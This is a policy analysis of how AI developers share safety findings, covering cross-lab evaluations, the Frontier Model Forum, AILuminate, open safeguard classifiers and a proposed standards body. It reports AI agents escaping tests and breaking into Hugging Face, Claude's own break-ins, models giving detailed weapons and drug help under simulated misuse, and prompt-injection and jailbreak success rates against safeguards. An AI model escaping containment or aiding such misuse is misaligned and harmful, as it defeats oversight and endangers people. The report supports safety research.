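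Claude did better on tests of whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores for protecting a hidden password. Claude also slightly outperformed o3 when users spent several messages trying to talk the model out of its instructions. However, human testers had developed those conversations against OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude, so attacks designed for Claude might have worked better.

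Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in hand-written scenarios and in long conversations with automated agents based on Claude. According to an online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with simulated misuse much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. The three models gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied heavily on Claude to score the results, which could have biased them, and that its test set-up might have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

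Such tests are useful partly because different researchers think of different things to try. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote in its report that these scenarios can be designed in so many ways that no single team could explore them all. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's scenarios covered unusual subjects that OpenAI's own tests did not emphasise.

It is less clear that the exercise made either company's models more robust. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it released that model in early August, only weeks after the tests, and partly credited the improvements to its own new training method. The tests may have confirmed OpenAI's priorities without changing them.

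According to TechBriefly, Anthropic later cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken terms of service that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety tests. Still, it can be hard to distinguish studying a rival's model for safety from studying it for commercial gain. In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Zaremba describes the broader problem as how to set a standard for collaboration while companies compete for talent, users and the best products.

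### The agreement that fell through

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a more formal arrangement. According to a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year to test each other's models for flaws and possible dangers. Each would have had access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

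A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's AI apparently collapsed after reaching the contract stage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a podcast's summary of the reporting, which said that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". This third-hand account doesn't say which company withdrew.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles. One is distillation, since a tester collects many of the answers it would need to train a copy. The proposed ban on keeping data would have reduced that risk, though Anthropic or OpenAI might have doubted that it could verify the other's compliance. The other obstacle is liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI kept selling the model, someone harmed by it could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar to cross-testing, said the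 liability for ignoring such a warning would be "enormous".

Liability seems the more plausible obstacle, because the reported terms did nothing to remove it. But a rival can already create the same written record by testing a released model and publishing the results, as both companies did in 2025. The lawyers may have objected to something that never became public, or executives may have had more urgent work.

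Even if the companies had signed the agreement, it would have helped find flaws only after customers had started using a model. The US government's agreements with developers allow testing before release, when a flaw is easier to fix and has not yet hurt anyone. Companies can more easily accept such testing from a government evaluator than from their closest competitor.

The companies stayed in contact after the deal failed. On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that they needed no antitrust waiver to do so. Claims Journal reports that Lehane cited airlines as a precedent, but its account gives no details of what the three companies had exchanged.

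### When a rival's information led to a change

The best test of sharing is whether the recipient did something it would not otherwise have done. The table lists the clearest cases on record, along with the Forum's exchange.

| What the rival learned | How it learned it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's design for a probe | Published research | Google DeepMind used it as a baseline and built better probes for Gemini |
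| A way past Fable 5's safeguards, found at Amazon | A report that also reached the US government | Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases |
| OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face | Public announcements | Anthropic searched its own tests, found three break-ins and paused some training |
| Weaknesses that Anthropic found in OpenAI's models | Joint tests | OpenAI said they generally matched its existing priorities |
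| Jailbreaks and other flaws from Forum members | Private exchange | Members made improvements, according to the Forum |

Google DeepMind's probes are the best example of a robustness technique passing from one competitor to another. Both companies published their work, so anyone can follow the steps. The Amazon case is the best example of a flaw report leading to a fix, but it was unusual because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor, and Anthropic had to repair the flaw while government restrictions kept the model off the market. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a company would act on a private report from an ordinary rival.

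The Hugging Face incident shows how valuable a hint from a competitor can be. OpenAI's failure gave Anthropic a reason to review all 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic found its own three break-ins only through that review. If each break-in was confined to a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one.

Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. For several weeks, it also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by September, while some high-risk parts remained on hold until Anthropic had reviewed them or improved its monitoring. These changes concerned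 how to keep a model inside a test, not how to resist attackers. The information also became public only after another company had a break-in, so it's weak evidence that developers volunteer bad news.

The Forum's statements do not identify any flaw that one member fixed because another had reported it, though members may well have fixed many. A company might not want to reveal that it had been vulnerable, and describing the jailbreak could help attackers use it on other models. Outsiders can therefore trace the effects of published research much more easily than those of the private exchange, even though the exchange is the better channel for reporting an unfixed jailbreak.

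### A club without inspectors

The Forum has some of the features that helped other industries share information. Its members all have reason to fear a catastrophe, they keep shared information confidential, and they accept limits on its use, much as nuclear utilities do with INPO's reports.

The Forum's public documents don't describe a minimum contribution or a penalty for members that withhold information, whereas the Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute before they can benefit. A Forum member could share only its least important jailbreaks, and the other five companies would struggle to notice and would have no obvious way to punish it.

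The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It recommends that taking part in an exchange not automatically trigger a legal duty to report to the government, and that companies use voluntary channels for near misses. This would make members more willing to talk, but regulators might never learn of a near miss. The case for it is therefore stronger if someone outside the companies can check that members act on what they hear.

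Companies can report only the failures they notice. After OpenAI described what its agents did, researchers said the agents had used at least ten more sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The article also describes how much effort Anthropic needed to find out what its own models had done. Six companies could honestly report that their exchange was working while all of them missed the same flaw.

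An outside tester could measure the Forum's results without publishing any jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models from several developers, so it could record the date members shared a jailbreak, try it on each member's models, and try it again, along with reworded versions, 30 days later. It could run the same tests on models from companies outside the Forum, but simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, since members may fix flaws faster for other reasons. The Forum's plan to include non-members would allow a better comparison. If SpaceXAI joined, for instance, the institute could compare how long the company took to fix such jailbreaks before and after it began receiving the reports.

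## Case reports: shared benchmarks, open safety tools and standards bodies in AI

A company can help make rival models more robust without telling rivals how it protects its own. It can take part in a shared benchmark, release a tool that anyone can run, or join an industry standards body. Some of these arrangements already exist, but the most ambitious was still a plan in autumn 2026.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Status | Known effect |
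|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Safety tests and grades | Running since 2024 | Published grades, but no proof that they changed any model |
| Open safeguard models and ROOST | Free tools | Available | Downloads, but no count of attacks stopped |
| EU code of practice | Reports to a regulator | Published in July 2025 | Unclear |
| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents | Signed in November 2026 | Too recent to judge |
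| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Lessons from incidents | Proposed in August 2026 | None yet |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Common standards and approved auditors | Planned for launch by early 2027 | None yet |

### Grades that buyers can compare

AILuminate is a standard safety test for chatbots that lets buyers compare results. The MLCommons consortium published the first full version in December 2024, after academics worked on it with engineers from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The test has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. A group of AI models classifies each answer as acceptable or not.

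A chatbot's grade depends on how it compares with a reference based on small open-weight models. If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that does so on fewer than 1% is graded "very good", 1% to 3% is "good", 3% to 6% is "fair", and anything worse is "poor". The top grade, "excellent", requires a rate below 0.1% regardless of how well the reference does.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, Google's small Gemma 2 and one of Microsoft's Phi models scored "very good". OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model scored "good". OLMo, a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, scored "poor".

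Those grades are a poor guide to robustness, because most of the prompts ask for something harmful without trying to trick the model. In October 2025 MLCommons released a trial version of a jailbreak benchmark, which compares a model's answers to the same requests with and without a jailbreak. Of 39 text models, 35 did worse under attack, and the average share of safe answers fell by almost 20 percentage points. For a model that starts at 95%, a 20-point fall means five times as many unsafe answers. A buyer choosing between two models needs a separate score for each, not an average across all of them.

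A grade that buyers trust gives a weak developer a reason to catch up, but it can also make a strong developer less willing to share its techniques. In the worked example on sharing, a developer gained customers worth $40 million when a rival had an incident. If trusted grades helped those customers find a safer model faster and raised that gain to $70 million, the yearly benefit of sharing a technique would fall from $4.6 million to $2.8 million.

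AILuminate's design avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's grade doesn't fall when OpenAI improves, because AILuminate grades each system against a set of small models rather than the best competitor. A ranking would discourage sharing more, since one company could rise only if another fell.

### When a good score means little

Developers can overfit to a benchmark by training a model on prompts much like the ones in the test. MLCommons's hidden prompts help to detect this. If a model gives bad answers to 0.5% of the practice prompts but 2% of the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it too closely on the practice set. However, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can record the hidden prompts during an official test, so MLCommons has to keep replacing them.

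Selective reporting can make a model look better even if it wasn't trained on the test. Suppose a model resists 90% of attacks on average, and its score typically varies by two percentage points between equally good tests. A developer that runs five tests and publishes only the best result will report about 92.3% on average. A single official test removes that choice, but a developer can still advertise whichever benchmarks its model does best on.

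A benchmark is saturated when so many models do well that it no longer distinguishes them. Under AILuminate's rules, a model that fails on 0.09% of prompts and one that fails on 0.01% both get "excellent". On 12,000 hidden prompts, that is about 11 bad answers compared with about one. Harder prompts, or attackers who adapt to each model, would distinguish them again.

It's hard to tell whether AILuminate has made models safer, because developers had many other reasons to improve them. Researchers could check whether models improved more on the hazards AILuminate covers than on similar ones it leaves out. If they did, it would suggest developers had paid attention to the benchmark, but they might only have learned to pass it.

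### Safeguards that anyone can download

A safeguard classifier that takes only text as input can work with any company's model, so a developer can help competitors by giving one away. Meta did so in December 2023 with Llama Guard, a model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of harm. Google released ShieldGemma in 2024, and Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba have released similar models.

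OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, lets a company write its own policy in ordinary language. The model reads the policy along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it, so the company can change its rules without retraining the model. OpenAI warned that this takes more time and computing power than a conventional classifier, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate.

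Meta has also released LlamaFirewall, a free set of defences for AI agents. In simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, two of its parts together cut the success rate of prompt injections from 17.6% to 1.75%, but also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%. The injections were not designed to get past LlamaFirewall. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to Meta's Prompt Guard, the detector that LlamaFirewall uses for jailbreaks and injections, succeeded more than 90% of the time. A company that relied on the free tool alone would be much less safe than the first result suggests.

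ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that develops and maintains free safety software. It began in February 2025 with support from OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and others, and it worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. Its early work focused mainly on protecting children on online platforms, which overlaps only partly with stopping jailbreaks. But its funding shows that competitors will jointly pay for a public good, at least on a small scale. ROOST raised about $27 million for its first four years, less than $7 million a year, and companies that contributed nothing can use the tools.

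### Why companies give safeguards away

Meta, Google and OpenAI had all released open-weight models before they released these classifiers. A business that downloads one of those models has to arrange its own safeguards, so a free classifier makes the model easier to adopt. Anthropic, which sells access to models on its own servers, has less to gain from releasing classifiers and has kept its own private.

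Developers also lose little by giving away general-purpose classifiers, and most of the classifiers they have released are of this kind. In von Hippel's terms, the extra profit from being the only company with a hate-speech filter is small, because competitors can build their own. A classifier that protects a flagship model from people seeking weapons is more valuable to keep, and releasing it would let attackers practise against it undetected.

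Free tools can help set a standard too. Later versions of Meta's Llama Guard use the hazard categories from MLCommons, so a business can use similar categories to test its chatbot and filter its messages. Meta gains if customers and regulators come to expect the categories that its tools already use. However, a classifier trained on a benchmark's categories may do well on that benchmark and still miss harms outside those categories.

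Companies may also want a reputation for helping, or hope that outsiders will find and fix mistakes for free. The release of a tool doesn't show which motive mattered most.

The easiest measure of an open safety tool's adoption is its download count, which Hugging Face displays for the models it hosts. Download counts can greatly overstate or understate use. One company's automated system might download the same file a thousand times, while another company might download it once and use it to screen messages from millions of people. A better measure would be the share of AI services that run the tool, along with the number of attacks it stops that their existing defences would have missed.

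### An exchange for incidents and near misses

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and others launched after the Hugging Face break-in, wants to share both tools and lessons from failures. On August 4, 2026, it announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). By then the alliance had more than 120 member organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, said companies usually investigate AI security incidents internally, so others learn little from them.

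Under the draft principles, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would promptly notify any organisation affected and help members work out what went wrong by examining the safeguards, monitoring and human decisions as well as the model. It could then publish tests, detection rules and advice for anyone to use. No single supplier could control the findings, and the same process would apply to open and proprietary systems. The alliance has invited outsiders to help write the detailed rules.

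SAFE would combine a club good with a public good, because the original reports would stay confidential but anyone could use the published guidance. Withholding the details from most members makes sense in such a large group, since every extra recipient raises the risk of a leak.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, expects near misses to be the most valuable part. An agent that tests a boundary and fails doesn't make the news, and the behaviour may leave no software flaw to patch. If agents get past a boundary once in 20 attempts, a system that collects near misses could have 20 cases to study instead of one.

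SAFE resembles the reporting system that NASA runs for pilots, but without the protection from penalties. Its backers want it to focus on learning rather than blame, but reports would remain subject to existing laws and contracts, so a regulator or a customer's lawyer might use an incident against the company that reported it. The draft principles also set no minimum contribution that would discourage free riding. SAFE would need to solve at least one of these problems to get the reports that companies are most reluctant to share.

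### What governments have asked developers to share

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly asks developers to share information with regulators. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They must also submit an initial report on any serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports where necessary to reduce risks, and can remove sensitive details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

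None of this requires a company to give a competitor a classifier or a jailbreak. Companies would learn from each other's reports only if the AI Office passed on the lessons. The code could also have an indirect effect, since a company that has to explain its safeguards to a regulator may look harder for better ones.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to sharing between developers. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines, and neither Google nor Meta signed.

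Meta did sign a separate voluntary accord at the White House, along with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord's commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, which the administration was considering making binding. An auditor who found the same flaw at two of these companies could warn the second only if the auditor's contract with the first allowed it.

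### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI began with a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. AI companies would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

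The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. To address overfitting and saturation, Hassabis proposed that the body replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write hidden ones without the developers' help.

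Several of Hassabis's competitors liked the idea. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares that agency to the FAA and reports that it would be able to block model releases from its first day.

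Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House initially seemed interested. Within three days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). According to Kahn, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would have overseen the new body too.

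The government's part of the plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The fullest account of what followed is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed the plan, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did any more.

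Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an AI safety standards body by the time Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

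At that point the Authority had a tentative name and a working group, but no chief executive. The group had discussed candidates including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had considered the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its list.

### What the Authority would do

The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. According to 李, it would also work out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and decide which outside auditors are qualified to check them.

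The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. The companies had also not settled how to divide the work or who could join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the Authority's enforcement powers were still undefined.

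Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the Authority could include them later if their models reached its threshold. This is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent people from getting dangerous help, since they can choose any model. In Hassabis's original plan, the rules could have covered every frontier model offered in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. A private body can't impose its rules on companies that don't join.

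Kahn points out that even under the original plan, a country could have developed a dangerous model for its own military, since it wouldn't have needed to sell the model to Americans.

### Would it spread robustness or protect its founders?

The Authority's main advantage for spreading robustness is that an outside tester could compare rival models without giving either company access to the other's secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently failed to agree on testing each other's models, possibly because of distillation or legal liability. A neutral tester would greatly reduce the risk of distillation, because the company collecting the answers wouldn't be a competitor. It could also warn members about flaws their models share. Liability would remain a problem, since a written warning from the Authority could be used in court as easily as one from a rival.

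A common standard could also encourage companies to trade techniques. If the standard required a model to resist 99% of a set of attacks, a developer at 95% would have a reason to pay for help, and one at 99.5% could sell it. But the stronger company wouldn't have to help, and might prefer its rival to fail.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. FINRA can impose penalties with legal backing, yet Kahn describes critics who find it too lenient. The Authority would have to rely on publicity, or on customers and insurers that insisted on its approval. Kahn cites a public comment on Hassabis's plan in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says a voluntary system needs independent audits and a clear route to a mandatory one. The chemical industry's experience with outside certification suggests the audits would have to check results as well as management systems.

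Some people who know the industry doubt that another organisation would solve the problem. Three of the Authority's planned founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new bodies without solving the underlying problem. The Authority would add something only if it did work the Forum doesn't, such as checking whether members had fixed the flaws they heard about.

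Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a harsher accusation in September, saying that the leading American developers were forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with those developers, so it also has an interest in what the rules say.

Assessment costs are one way the rules could favour the founders. If preparing a model for review cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 5% for one with $100 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups. But a smaller company would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor, and the founders would have helped set that threshold.

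The tests could also exclude competitors. For example, a rule requiring a classifier that users can't switch off would exclude open-weight models. A limit on how often attacks succeed would let developers choose their own defences. But if testers could retrain a model first, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can, many open-weight models would probably fail that test too. Their exclusion would then reflect a real danger, even though it also helped the founders. To judge whether an exclusion reflected a real danger or only helped the founders, outsiders would need to see the test results and the reasons for each threshold.
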